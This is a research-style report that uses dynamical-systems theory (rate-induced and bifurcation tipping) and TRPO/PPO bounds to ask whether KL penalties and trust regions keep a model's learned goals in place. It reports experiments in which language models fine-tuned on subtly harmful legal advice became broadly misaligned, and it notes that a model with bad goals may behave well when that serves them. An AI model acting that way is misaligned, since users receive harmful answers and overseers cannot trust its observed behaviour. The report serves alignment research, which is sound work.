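# Trust regions and KL penalties as rate limits: do they keep a learner's goals in place?

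## The question and the ideas it needs

Trust regions and KL penalties restrain a machine-learning model while it learns. A trust region limits how far the model's behaviour may move in a single training step. A KL penalty lowers the model's training score as its behaviour drifts from that of an earlier copy. Developers adopted them to keep training stable and to stop models from optimizing a flawed score too far. Whether they also keep a model's goals in place is a separate question. Dynamical-systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time, gives one reason to think they might. Some systems stay in a stable state when outside conditions shift slowly but leave it when the same shift happens quickly. If training works like that, a limit on change could protect the goals a model already has.

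In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model already trained to follow instructions and behave acceptably, and trained it further on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful legal advice. They then asked it 24 general, open-ended questions. Before the extra training, 0.08% of its answers counted as misaligned; afterwards 25.29% did. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow set of bad examples emergent misalignment. When the team repeated the training with a KL penalty toward the original model, the figure was 2.21%. However, the model also learned less of what the examples taught. With the penalty, 8.73% of its answers to unseen legal questions were harmful, compared with 22.73% without it.

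Slowing training down can have a similar effect. The learning rate is the multiplier that sets how much each training step changes the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that lowering it removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the new task. A limit on distance and a limit on speed both seem to have preserved something, but they may have done so for different reasons, and what they preserved may not have been a goal.

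### Policies and the distance between them

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as his first example. The situation is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat's policy starts close to random. Each update makes the actions that led to more reward a little more probable, and after many updates the policy settles on switching the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

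For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is a neural network. An update is one change to the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements to score answers. In the legal-advice experiment, Kaczér and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward; each update raises the probability of the example answers. A KL penalty works with either method.

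KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes it is

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The order matters. Suppose a model faces a dangerous request and can do only two things. The old policy refuses with probability 0.99 and complies with probability 0.01. After further training the new policy does each half the time. Then

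$$D_{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}\approx 1.61,$$

$$D_{KL}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new})=0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.5}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.5}\approx 0.64.$$

The first number is larger because the new policy often does something that the old one almost never did. The usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning uses the first order, with the reference model (a fixed earlier copy) second. Lambert notes that some algorithms use the reverse order in their trust-region calculations.

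A divergence between two language models also depends on the prompts it is averaged over. Kaczér and colleagues computed theirs on the training examples, so the penalty in the legal run covered only legal questions and left out the 24 general ones. The model's answers to the general questions still stayed mostly acceptable. That is encouraging, but the definition of KL divergence doesn't guarantee it, because two policies can agree closely on one set of prompts and differ widely on another.

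### Attractors and basins

A ball rolling through thick syrup over ground with two valleys and a ridge between them will come to rest at the bottom of one valley. If a small push moves it partway up the slope, it rolls back, but if a push carries it over the ridge, it rolls into the other valley and stays there. Each valley bottom is an attractor, a state to which the system returns after small disturbances. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting points that lead to it, which here is all the ground on its side of the ridge.

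Now let somebody reshape the ground while the ball is rolling. Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin (2023), in *Rate-Induced Tipping*, write this situation as

$$\dot{x}=f(x,\Lambda(rt)),$$

where $x$ is the state (the ball's position), $\dot{x}$ is its rate of change, $\Lambda$ is an external input that reshapes the ground, and $r$ sets how fast the input runs through its values. Double $r$ and the same reshaping takes half the time. If one stops the input at any moment, what remains is a fixed landscape, which the authors call the frozen system, with valleys and ridges that one can map. As the input runs, the valley bottoms and the ridges move. The ball tracks its valley if it stays close to the moving bottom. It can lose the valley because the valley itself disappears, which happens at any speed, or because the ground moves faster than some critical rate and the ridge slides past the lagging ball.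 The rate in question belongs to the input. It is not the speed of the ball.

For a network in training, the weights correspond to the ball's position. The landscape corresponds to the training objective, which assigns a value to every setting of the weights, together with the rule that turns slopes into updates. The outside input is anything the developers change on their own schedule, such as the data, the prompts, the reward model or the strength of a penalty.

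The analogy is imperfect in two ways. First, in reinforcement learning the policy generates the answers on which it then trains, so the landscape shifts partly because the ball has moved, not just because of an outside input. Second, the input in the legal-advice experiment jumps once, when the harmful examples arrive, and then stays constant instead of changing gradually. The outcome then depends on whether the original weights lie in a valley of the new, fixed landscape. Training without a penalty carried the model well away from its old behaviour, which suggests that they don't. If so, slower training would only have delayed the loss of that behaviour. The KL penalty helped in a different way, by adding a slope back toward the starting point.

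### Update size, total distance and the speed of outside change

The word "slow" can refer to any of the three quantities in the table below, which are easy to confuse. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, restrain the first. A KL penalty toward a reference model restrains the second.

| Quantity | What one compares | What restrains it | In the picture of the ball |
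|---|---|---|---|
| Update size | The policy just before and just after one update | TRPO, PPO | The length of one step |
| Total distance | The current policy and a fixed reference model | A KL penalty | The distance from the starting point |
| Speed of outside change | The objective or data now and a little later | A gradual schedule for new data or rewards | The speed at which the ground moves |

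Small updates can add up to a large change in the policy even when their KL divergences sum to very little. Suppose each update to the model that refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100 raises its log-odds of complying, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 0.1. After 46 updates the model complies half the time. The divergence of the last policy from the first is 1.61, but no single update has a divergence above 0.00125, and all 46 sum to only about 0.025. A log of step sizes would therefore look reassuring throughout the run. The sum is so small because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. Taking twice as many steps of half the size roughly halves the sum, though the model ends up in the same place.

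A penalty on total distance, by contrast, does not limit the pace, so a policy can use up most of its allowance early and stay there. Lambert describes much research on learning from human feedback as a study of how to spend such a "KL budget". He also reports a finding that gives good reason to care about the total. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal showed that the loss of earlier skills after fine-tuning closely followed the KL divergence between the final and initial policies ($R^2=0.96$), even though they measured the divergence only on data from the new task. But that result concerns performance on earlier tasks, and a model can keep a skill while the goals it uses the skill for change.

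Neither kind of limit controls the speed of outside change. A developer who uses PPO can replace the whole dataset overnight or blend in the new data over several weeks, with the same limit on each update. In the picture of the ball, a smaller permitted update is thicker syrup. Thicker syrup doesn't slow the ground, so the ball falls further behind when the ground moves.

The analogy with rate-induced tipping (Wieczorek and colleagues' term for losing a stable state that still exists, because conditions changed too fast) therefore depends on which quantity a method limits. The learning-rate result in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* shows how hard it can be to separate speed from total distance travelled. A lower learning rate shrinks each update, and if the number of updates stays the same, it also reduces the total distance. In the same work, models mastered the new task before they became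 misaligned, and stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of the task performance. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that distance mattered rather than speed.

### What counts as a learned goal

In this report, a learned goal is a trained model's disposition to bring about certain outcomes across many situations. Researchers infer it from behaviour rather than reading it directly from the weights, and good behaviour in training is not enough to identify it.

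Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed why with CoinRun, a simple video game. In training, their agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had produced identical behaviour throughout training, so only a new situation could distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues call the reward that an agent appears to pursue its behavioural objective. Formally, one infers it by multiplying a prior weight for each candidate reward function by the probability of the observed actions if the agent were pursuing that reward. Several candidates may remain plausible. For example, the CoinRun agent might have been heading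 for the tall wall at the end of the level, and the researchers needed further tests to favour "go right".

These agents trained with PPO, but its limit on updates did not determine which goal they learned. Placing coins randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results.

Some philosophers doubt that there are goals to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, in which a system is directed toward a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it is optimising for that goal. A mouse that keeps moving toward cheese would qualify. But in a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good, so aimless wandering looks optimal. It is also unclear whether the goal is this cheese or any cheese, or cheese now rather than later. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that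 such a measure only captures how well a formal model fits a system. Their objection applies most strongly to claims about what a system's goal really is. Running the same tests before and after further training can address the narrower question of whether a tendency survived, provided the tests include situations in which rival descriptions of the goal predict different behaviour.

Behavioural tests can also be misleading about an agent's goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an agent may fail to reach a goal through lack of skill, and that a model with bad goals may behave well when good behaviour serves them. They had a language model steer through small grids toward a target square. Its moves got worse as the grids grew, though there was no reason to suppose that its goal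 had changed. In 17% of runs it also picked up a key that opened nothing, and we can't tell from that count alone whether it had a goal of collecting keys or was distracted.

The experiments on language models therefore measure proxies for a model's goals. Kaczér and colleagues use a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so answers too garbled to judge are not counted as misaligned. Each score in the legal-advice comparison comes from a single run. The main misalignment score in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) rests on 44 prompts. The paper's tests of a wider range of behaviours followed a similar trend, which is some evidence that a short questionnaire reflects something broad. These scores still measure only answers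 to test questions, and any conclusion about goals must be inferred from them.

### Kinds of evidence

Theorems are the most certain evidence available, but also the narrowest. Wieczorek and colleagues prove that a system tracks its moving stable state if the input changes slowly enough. Their proof assumes smooth motion and an input that settles to a constant, whereas a training run moves in separate, noisy steps. Readers can check every part of a mechanism in a small model with one or two variables, but that doesn't establish whether a large network contains the same mechanism.

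Controlled fine-tuning experiments, which vary the penalty or the learning rate and compare the resulting models, come closer to practice. Their results can depend heavily on the model chosen. For example, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of the 12 open models it covered. Reports of large training runs describe the systems people use, but they are the hardest to interpret. Lambert notes that developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. Also, when a run uses one penalty setting throughout, there is no matching run without the penalty to compare it with.

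## Dynamical-systems theory: when slow change keeps a system on its attractor

The simplest system that can lose a stable state because its surroundings change too fast has one variable, $x$, and one outside input, $L$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=(x+L)^2-1.$$

If $L$ stays fixed, $x$ can rest at two points, a stable one at $x=-L-1$ and an unstable one at $x=-L+1$. From anywhere left of the unstable point, $x$ slides back to the stable one, and from anywhere right of it, $x$ runs off towards infinity. In the picture of the ball in syrup, $-L-1$ is the valley bottom and $-L+1$ is the ridge, with a bottomless drop beyond it. Raising $L$ slides the whole landscape to the left without changing its shape. The valley bottom stays 2 units from the ridge and no value of $L$ can destroy the valley, so if the ball leaves it, the cause must be the landscape's motion.

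### A steady rise

Suppose $L$ rises at a constant speed $r$. It helps to measure the ball's position relative to the moving landscape, with $y=x+L$. The valley bottom is then always at $y=-1$ and the ridge at $y=1$. Since $dy/dt=dx/dt+dL/dt$,

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=y^2-1+r.$$

The right-hand side is zero at $y=-\sqrt{1-r}$, which is stable, and at $y=+\sqrt{1-r}$, which is unstable. So as the landscape moves, the ball settles a fixed distance behind the valley bottom. This lag is $1-\sqrt{1-r}$.

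At $r=0.1$ the lag is only about 0.05. At $r=0.75$ the ball settles at $y=-0.5$ and the point of no return has moved in from $1$ to $0.5$, so the distance between them is half what it was when the landscape was still. At the critical rate, $r=1$, the two points meet at $y=0$. At $r=1.25$ the equation becomes $dy/dt=y^2+0.25$, which is never zero, so the ball has nowhere to settle. If it starts at the valley bottom, it crosses the ridge after about 4.4 units of time and escapes.

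The reason is easy to see from the ball's own velocity, $y^2-1$. The fastest the ball can roll to the left is 1, which happens halfway between the valley bottom and the ridge. The valley moves left at speed $r$, and once $r$ exceeds 1 the ball can't keep up from any position on the slope. (Anything that caps the ball's own speed below 1 lowers the critical rate to that cap.)

Wieczorek and colleagues state the general condition that the system must converge on its attractor faster than the attractor moves through the space of states. The attractor's speed depends on both the input's speed and how far each unit of input moves the attractor. If each unit of $L$ moved the landscape by ten units, the critical speed for $L$ would be 0.1. A system can therefore tip under an input that looks slow compared with the system's recovery time.

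By the usual definition, whether a system has tipped depends on whether it ends up on its attractor once the input has settled. That definition fits poorly here, because the input never settles and a ball with a constant lag never reaches the valley bottom. Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau (2021), in *Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping*, propose checking whether nearby solutions still converge on the one that the system follows. For $r$ below 1 they do, because balls released near $y=-\sqrt{1-r}$ close in on it from both sides. A large lag doesn't in itself mean that the system has tipped. In one of their examples, $dx/dt=-(x-e^{rt})$, the system falls behind its attractor by an ever-growing distance but doesn't tip, because every solution converges on the same trailing path.

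### A rise that stops

Let $L$ rise from 0 to $M$ and stop there. The ball starts in the valley at $x=-1$, where its velocity is $(L-1)^2-1=L(L-2)$. This is zero or negative as long as $L$ is between 0 and 2, so if $M$ is below 2, the ball never moves to the right of where it started. The ridge stops at $1-M$, to the right of $-1$, so it never reaches the ball. This holds even if $L$ jumps to $M$ instantly.

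In this example, the system is protected if either the speed of $L$ stays below 1 or its total rise stays below 2. Both limits apply to the input, whereas a KL penalty restrains the policy, so the penalty isn't the direct counterpart of a limit on $M$.

When $M$ is above 2, a fast enough rise tips the system. If $L$ suddenly jumps by 3, the ridge moves to $x=-2$, past the ball. But briefly exceeding speed 1 may not tip the system, because the ball takes time to fall behind. At a steady speed of 1.25, $L$ has to rise by about 5.5 before the ball is over the ridge. If $L$ stops sooner, the ball rolls back into the valley.

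Slyman and Jones (2022), in *Rate and Noise-Induced Tipping Working in Concert*, use a smooth ramp with a total rise of 3:

$$L(t)=\frac{3}{2}\left(1+\tanh\frac{3rt}{2}\right).$$

This curve starts slowly, is steepest halfway up and then levels off. They give the critical value as $r=4/3$ and credit it to Perryman. Here $r$ scales the speed of $L$, which is $rL(3-L)$ and peaks at $9r/4$. At the critical value, $L$ therefore briefly moves at speed 3, three times the critical rate for a steady rise.

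One can check the result by hand. At $r=4/3$ the ball follows the straight line $x=-1-L/3$, which starts at the valley bottom when $L=0$ and ends on the ridge, at $x=-2$, when $L=3$. Substituting this line into the equation makes both sides equal to $-\tfrac{4}{9}L(3-L)$. The same calculation works for a ramp of this shape with any total $M$ above 2, and gives a critical peak speed of $M/(M-2)$.

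| Total rise of $L$ | Peak speed at which the ball loses the valley |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | None |
| 2.1 | 21 |
| 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 1.02 |

If $L$ rises by a total just above 2, only a very abrupt change is dangerous. As the total rise grows, the critical speed falls toward its steady value of 1. Ritchie and Sieber (2018), in *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping*, derive the same fall toward the steady value for a wider class of systems with long, gentle ramps. The critical speed also depends on the shape of the ramp. If $L$ rises by 3 at a constant speed, with an abrupt start and stop, the critical speed is about 2.2 instead of 3. So even this one-variable system has no single critical speed that applies to every way of changing the input.

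### What holds in general

Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek (2016), in *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension*, prove a general result that a system stays close to a moving stable state if its input changes slowly enough. If the input moves smoothly from one constant value to another, and the state persists without losing stability at every value in between, then for any tolerance there is a rate below which the system stays within that tolerance of the state throughout. The proof requires the attractor's pull to stay above some minimum strength along the entire path. Wieczorek and colleagues extend the result to inputs with several components. Neither theorem gives a value for this rate.

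Comparing the landscapes at different fixed inputs shows whether fast change could be dangerous. Wieczorek and colleagues call an attractor threshold unstable if its position at one value of the input crosses a threshold's position (the ridge, in one dimension) at another value. In the worked example, the valley bottom for $L_1$ is at $-1-L_1$ and the ridge for $L_2$ is at $1-L_2$. These coincide when $L_2-L_1=2$, so the attractor is threshold unstable when $L$ ranges over more than 2 units. Some input that covers that range will then tip the system.

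But not every input that covers it will make the ball tip. The ridge has to reach a place where the valley was earlier. If $L$ falls from 3 to 0, the landscape slides to the right and the ball lags on the side away from the ridge. The ball then can't tip, however fast $L$ changes, even though $L$ passes through the same values as before.

This sort of comparison can also prove that a one-dimensional system is safe. Ashwin and colleagues call a path forward basin stable if, at every moment, the attractor's current basin contains every earlier position of the attractor. They prove that a one-dimensional system on such a path tracks its attractor however fast the change happens. The worked example meets the condition when the total rise is below 2. They also show that, in one dimension, a small enough shift is safe at any speed.

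In the same paper, Ashwin and colleagues study a simple model of global temperature with two parameters, both of which depend on quantities such as the sun's output and the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects. As long as the stable climate persists, changing either parameter alone can't cause rate-induced tipping, but changing both together can, because the stable and unstable states can then move in the same direction, much as the valley and ridge do in the worked example.

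Forward basin stability rules out rate-induced tipping in one dimension, but not in two or more. In one dimension, a state inside a basin can only move straight towards the attractor. In higher dimensions it can take an indirect path, and a moving threshold may overtake it on the way. Kiers and Jones (2018), in *On Conditions for Rate-induced Tipping in Multi-Dimensional Dynamical Systems*, construct a two-dimensional system that is forward basin stable and still tips. This seriously limits any comparison with neural networks, which have a dimension for every weight.

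Kiers and Jones propose a stricter condition that works in any number of dimensions. It requires a region around the attractor that never shrinks, has the flow pointing inward everywhere on its boundary, and ends up inside the final basin. They say the condition is difficult to verify in concrete examples. A small enough shift satisfies it, because a single small ball around the original attractor can serve as the region throughout. Limiting the total shift therefore still protects the system in many dimensions, though nobody may know how small the shift must be.

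They also demonstrate tipping in the Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection with three variables. They raise one parameter along a smooth ramp from 15 to 23, a range in which the system has two stable points. When the ramp's rate parameter is 13, the system tracks the stable point where it started, but at 15 it ends up at the other one. Both points remain stable throughout, so inspecting them only at the start and end of the ramp would reveal no problem.

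A system with two or more variables can tip temporarily, crossing a threshold and making a large excursion before returning to the same attractor. Wieczorek and colleagues mention a type of nerve that adjusts to slow increases in voltage, even to very high levels, but fires when the voltage rises quickly enough.

A slower change is not always safer. Ashwin and colleagues give a one-dimensional example that tracks its attractor at low rates, tips at intermediate rates and tracks again at high ones. The attractor moves away and then returns, and for a while a threshold lies between it and its starting point. At low rates the system moves with the attractor and stays on the same side of the threshold. At intermediate rates it lags behind, and the threshold cuts it off from the attractor. At high rates the attractor returns before the system has moved much. Slowing a very fast change to an intermediate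 rate would therefore cause the tipping it was meant to prevent.

### When the attractor itself disappears

All these results about slow change assume that the attractor persists. If it doesn't, going slowly only buys time. Take a second system,

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x^2-1+p,$$

where $p$ is the level of an outside input. This is the equation for $y$ again, with $p$ in place of $r$, and so the stable and unstable points now approach each other as the input's level rises, however slowly it does so. They merge at $p=1$ and then vanish. A change of this kind in the set of stable states is a bifurcation, and the resulting loss is bifurcation-induced tipping.

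If $p$ starts at 0 and rises at a speed of 0.01, $x$ goes to infinity at about time 111. If $p$ rises ten times more slowly, this happens at about time 1,023. Slowing $p$ further delays the escape but doesn't prevent it as long as $p$ keeps rising. Stopping $p$ below 1 does prevent it, so a limit on the input's total change can protect against both kinds of tipping, while a limit on its speed protects against only one.

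| | Rate-induced tipping | Bifurcation-induced tipping |
|---|---|---|
| The old attractor | Still exists | Vanishes or becomes unstable |
| What triggers the loss | The input changes too fast | The input passes a critical level |
| Effect of a slow enough change | Prevents the loss | Postpones the loss |

Ashwin and colleagues define the bifurcation case as one where, at every sufficiently low rate of change, the system still ends up in a state that no continuous path of stable states connects to its starting point. They prove that the original branch must then contain a bifurcation.

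In training, introducing new data or a new reward gradually could therefore preserve a behaviour if its attractor moves but doesn't disappear. If the attractor disappears, the extra time may help the developers notice the loss, but it won't prevent it.

### Noise and the difficulty of predicting a critical rate

The calculations so far give an exact critical rate, but random disturbances can push the ball over the ridge even below that rate. A ball that lags halfway up the slope needs a much smaller kick to cross than a ball at the bottom. In the worked example with a steady rise, the barrier the ball has to climb has height $\tfrac{4}{3}(1-r)^{3/2}$, so at $r=0.75$ it is one eighth as high as at $r=0$.

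The chance of escape changes far more than the barrier's height does, because it depends exponentially on the height divided by the strength of the noise. Ritchie and Sieber use a standard approximation, Kramers' formula. At a noise level of 0.06, which they use in one of their simulations, the formula gives an average wait before escape of about 14 billion units of time when $L$ is still. When $L$ rises at 0.75, which is 25% below the critical speed, the average wait is about 100 units. The second figure is rough, since the formula assumes noise much weaker than the barrier.

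Slyman and Jones confirm the effect for their smooth ramp by calculating the most probable escape path and checking it against repeated random simulations. Noise and the ramp together tip the system when $r$ is well below $4/3$, with much higher probability than noise alone. Very slow change isn't perfectly safe either, because even weak noise eventually tips this system. With noise, a "safe rate" therefore has to mean one that keeps the probability of loss acceptably low over a stated period.

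There may be some warning before the system tips. In the worked example, the ball recovers from small pushes at a rate of $2\sqrt{1-r}$, which falls from 2 to 1 as $r$ goes from 0 to 0.75. Ritchie and Sieber cite earlier work on the same model in which the fluctuations became larger and more persistent before the closest approach to the critical rate. They also cite evidence that such indicators give false alarms in systems that tip purely by chance.

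Computing the critical rate in advance is harder. Wieczorek and colleagues describe a general method that treats the input as an extra coordinate of the system and searches for the value of $r$ at which the path from the old attractor lands exactly on the boundary between staying and leaving. The straight line from valley to ridge in the worked example is such a path. The method requires the equations of motion, the boundary in the final landscape and the whole future course of the input. In a system with many variables, the boundary can be a fractal, and sometimes there is no obvious boundary.

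Measurements near the attractor aren't enough to determine a safe rate of change. Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo (2021), in *Resilience of Dynamical Systems*, note that measures based on how quickly a system returns after a small disturbance don't capture the shape of the landscape further away. They call determining the global stability of a nonlinear system very challenging. Nobody has mapped the basins or their boundaries for a neural network with billions of weights. A developer can introduce a change more slowly and watch what happens, but the theory doesn't supply a maximum safe rate.

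## Policy-optimisation theory: what TRPO and PPO limit and guarantee

Reinforcement-learning theory gives a numerical limit on how far a policy can move in one update without risking a fall in expected reward. TRPO and PPO are both based on this result, although neither enforces the limit exactly. The limit applies to the policy's own movement, not to an outside input, and the reward is whichever one the developers are using at the time.

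### Why a policy gradient is reliable only near the old policy

A policy gradient is the direction in which to change a network's weights so that expected reward rises fastest. A training program estimates it by running the current policy and recording the results, then makes the actions that turned out better than usual more likely. The advantage $A_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$, minus the expected total from following $\pi$ from $s$. A reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The policy's return, $\eta(\pi)$, is its expected discounted total reward.

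Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, start from an exact formula for the return of a new policy $\pi'$:

$$\eta(\pi')=\eta(\pi)+\sum_s \rho_{\pi'}(s)\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,A_\pi(s,a).$$

Here $\rho_{\pi'}(s)$ is the discounted number of visits that the new policy makes to state $s$. These visits are unknown until the new policy runs, and the training data come from the old one. The surrogate objective, $L_\pi(\pi')$, is the same formula with $\rho_{\pi'}$ replaced by the old policy's visits, $\rho_\pi$. For a very small change in the weights, the two formulas agree in value and slope. They can differ badly after a large change, because the new policy may reach states that the old one rarely visited.

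Suppose a delivery robot passes two chargers and can skip either. Skipping one saves time and gives a reward of 1, skipping both drains the battery and gives $-10$, and using both gives 0. The old policy almost never skips. Under that policy, skipping the first charger has an advantage of 1, and so does skipping the second after using the first. If the new policy skips each charger with probability $p$, the predicted gain under the surrogate is therefore $2p$. The actual gain is $2p(1-p)-10p^2=2p-12p^2$.

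| Probability of skipping each charger | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.083 | 0.17 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 2 | −10 |

The prediction is good for small changes, but it keeps rising after the actual gain peaks at $p=1/12$, because the old policy almost never reaches the second charger having skipped the first. The gradient correctly shows that the robot should skip more often, but not how much more.

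### The TRPO bound

Schulman and colleagues bound the surrogate's error in terms of how much the two policies differ. They first measure this difference by total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the policies' action probabilities in a state. Its largest value in any state is $\alpha$. Both policies can then be run on shared random numbers so that, in any given state, they choose the same action with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

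The two policies visit the same states until they first disagree, so the surrogate accounts correctly for that first disagreement. It can be wrong only if they disagree again later. The chance that they have disagreed before step $t$ is at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. In any state, the new policy's expected advantage is at most $2\alpha\varepsilon$ in absolute value, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. These two bounds limit the error at step $t$ to $4\alpha\varepsilon\,(1-(1-\alpha)^t)$. With discounting, the errors at all steps add up to at most $4\varepsilon\gamma\alpha^2/(1-\gamma)^2$.

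The square of the total variation is never larger than the KL divergence, so

$$\eta(\pi')\;\ge\;L_\pi(\pi')-C\,\max_s D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot|s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

If the policy doesn't change, the KL divergence is zero and the right-hand side equals the current return. So when the program picks the policy that maximises the right-hand side, that maximum is at least the current return. The new policy's actual return is at least as high as the right-hand side, so it can't be lower than the current return. Repeating this step gives the improvement guarantee, which is a sequence of policies whose return never falls.

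With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the constant is $C=4\times0.99/0.01^2=39{,}600$, so an update with a KL divergence of 0.01 in the worst state has a penalty of 396. Schulman and colleagues use 0.01 in their experiments, but as a limit on the average KL. With a worst-state KL of 0.01, the old and new policies differ by at most 0.071 in total variation, so the new policy's expected advantage is at most about 0.14 in any state. The discounted visits add up to 100, so the surrogate can gain at most about 14. This is less than the penalty, so the theorem can't guarantee that the update improves the policy. For the theorem to guarantee any improvement, the worst-state KL would have to be below about 0.000013, nearly 800 times smaller.

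Tighter bounds help only a little. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a version with half the constant on total variation, and a tighter inequality between total variation and KL halves the constant again. The penalty for a KL of 0.01 is then 99, still far above 14.

When a language model is trained on whole answers, rewards are usually not discounted, so $\gamma=1$ and the original constant is infinite. Qi and colleagues derive a replacement in which the penalty is $2\xi T(T-1)$ times the square of the largest total variation, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward. For the delivery robot, $T=2$ and $\xi=10$, so the guaranteed gain is $2p-40p^2$. This is greatest at $p=0.025$, which is less than a third of the value of $p$ that maximises the actual gain.

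The guarantee becomes useless for long answers. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers an answer of 4,096 tokens with a reward between 0 and 1, where the KL divergence at any token is at most 0.0001. Under the classical bound, the surrogate can be wrong by up to 1,677. The paper's tighter bounds reduce this to 8.2, or 4.1 if the total variation is also known, but both figures still exceed the whole range of the reward.

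In a long answer, a change to one token affects everything after it. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore sets stricter limits on early tokens than on later ones and also limits the divergence that accumulates along the answer.

### The step that TRPO takes

Schulman and colleagues keep the surrogate but replace the penalty with a fixed limit, $\delta$:

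$$\text{maximise } L_\pi(\pi')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}\big[D_{KL}(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot|s))\big]\le\delta.$$

TRPO limits the average KL divergence between the old and new policies over the states the old policy visits, because limiting the maximum over every possible state is usually impractical. "Trust Region Policy Optimization" could compare the two limits only on cart-pole, a simple balancing task. The version that limited the maximum learned somewhat more slowly, and the paper concludes that limiting the average has a similar effect.

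To turn this into a change of weights, write the change as $\Delta$ and the slope of the surrogate as $g$. For a small change, the surrogate's gain is roughly $g^{\top}\Delta$ and the average KL is roughly $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$. The matrix $F$, known as the Fisher information matrix, captures how strongly small changes in the weights alter the policy's probabilities. At the best point within the limit, the slope of the gain is proportional to the slope of the KL, so $g=\lambda F\Delta$ for some number $\lambda$. The direction of the step is therefore $F^{-1}g$, the natural gradient. Substituting it into $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}F\Delta=\delta$ fixes the length:

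$$\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^{\top}F^{-1}g}}\;F^{-1}g.$$

This step moves the weights less in directions that change the policy's behaviour a lot, whereas an ordinary gradient step treats all weights alike. Its length doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies $g$ by ten, and the formula cancels this out. Strong and weak rewards both lead to a step that uses the whole KL allowance, so $\delta$ is a target as well as an upper limit.

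Because the formula is approximate, TRPO also checks each step. In the earlier example, the model refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100. If the reward favours complying, the formula with $\delta=0.01$ raises the chance of complying from 1% to 4.0%, but the actual KL of that change is 0.017, which is above the limit. TRPO shortens such a step until the measured KL is within the limit and the surrogate has improved. Schulman and colleagues report that without this check, the algorithm occasionally took steps that wrecked performance.

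The largest change the limit allows raises compliance to 3.1%. The limit on the next update is measured from that new policy. If every update makes the largest change allowed, the model complies more than half the time after ten updates.

That calculation assumes that every state looks like the dangerous request. If such requests are rare, a limit on the average KL divergence allows a much faster change. If refusals fall from 99% to 50% on these requests, the KL divergence there is 0.64. But if they make up only one training prompt in 100 and the policy stays the same on the rest, the average rises by only 0.0064, so a single update can make the whole change within the limit. Li and colleagues prove that no function of the average KL can bound the maximum, because a large change in a rare enough situation adds almost nothing to the average.

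There is a guarantee for steps with an average limit, but it is of a weaker kind. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, showed that one can replace the maximum divergence in the bound with an average. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use this to limit how much a single trust-region update can reduce the return:

$$\eta(\pi_{k+1})-\eta(\pi_k)\;\ge\;-\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

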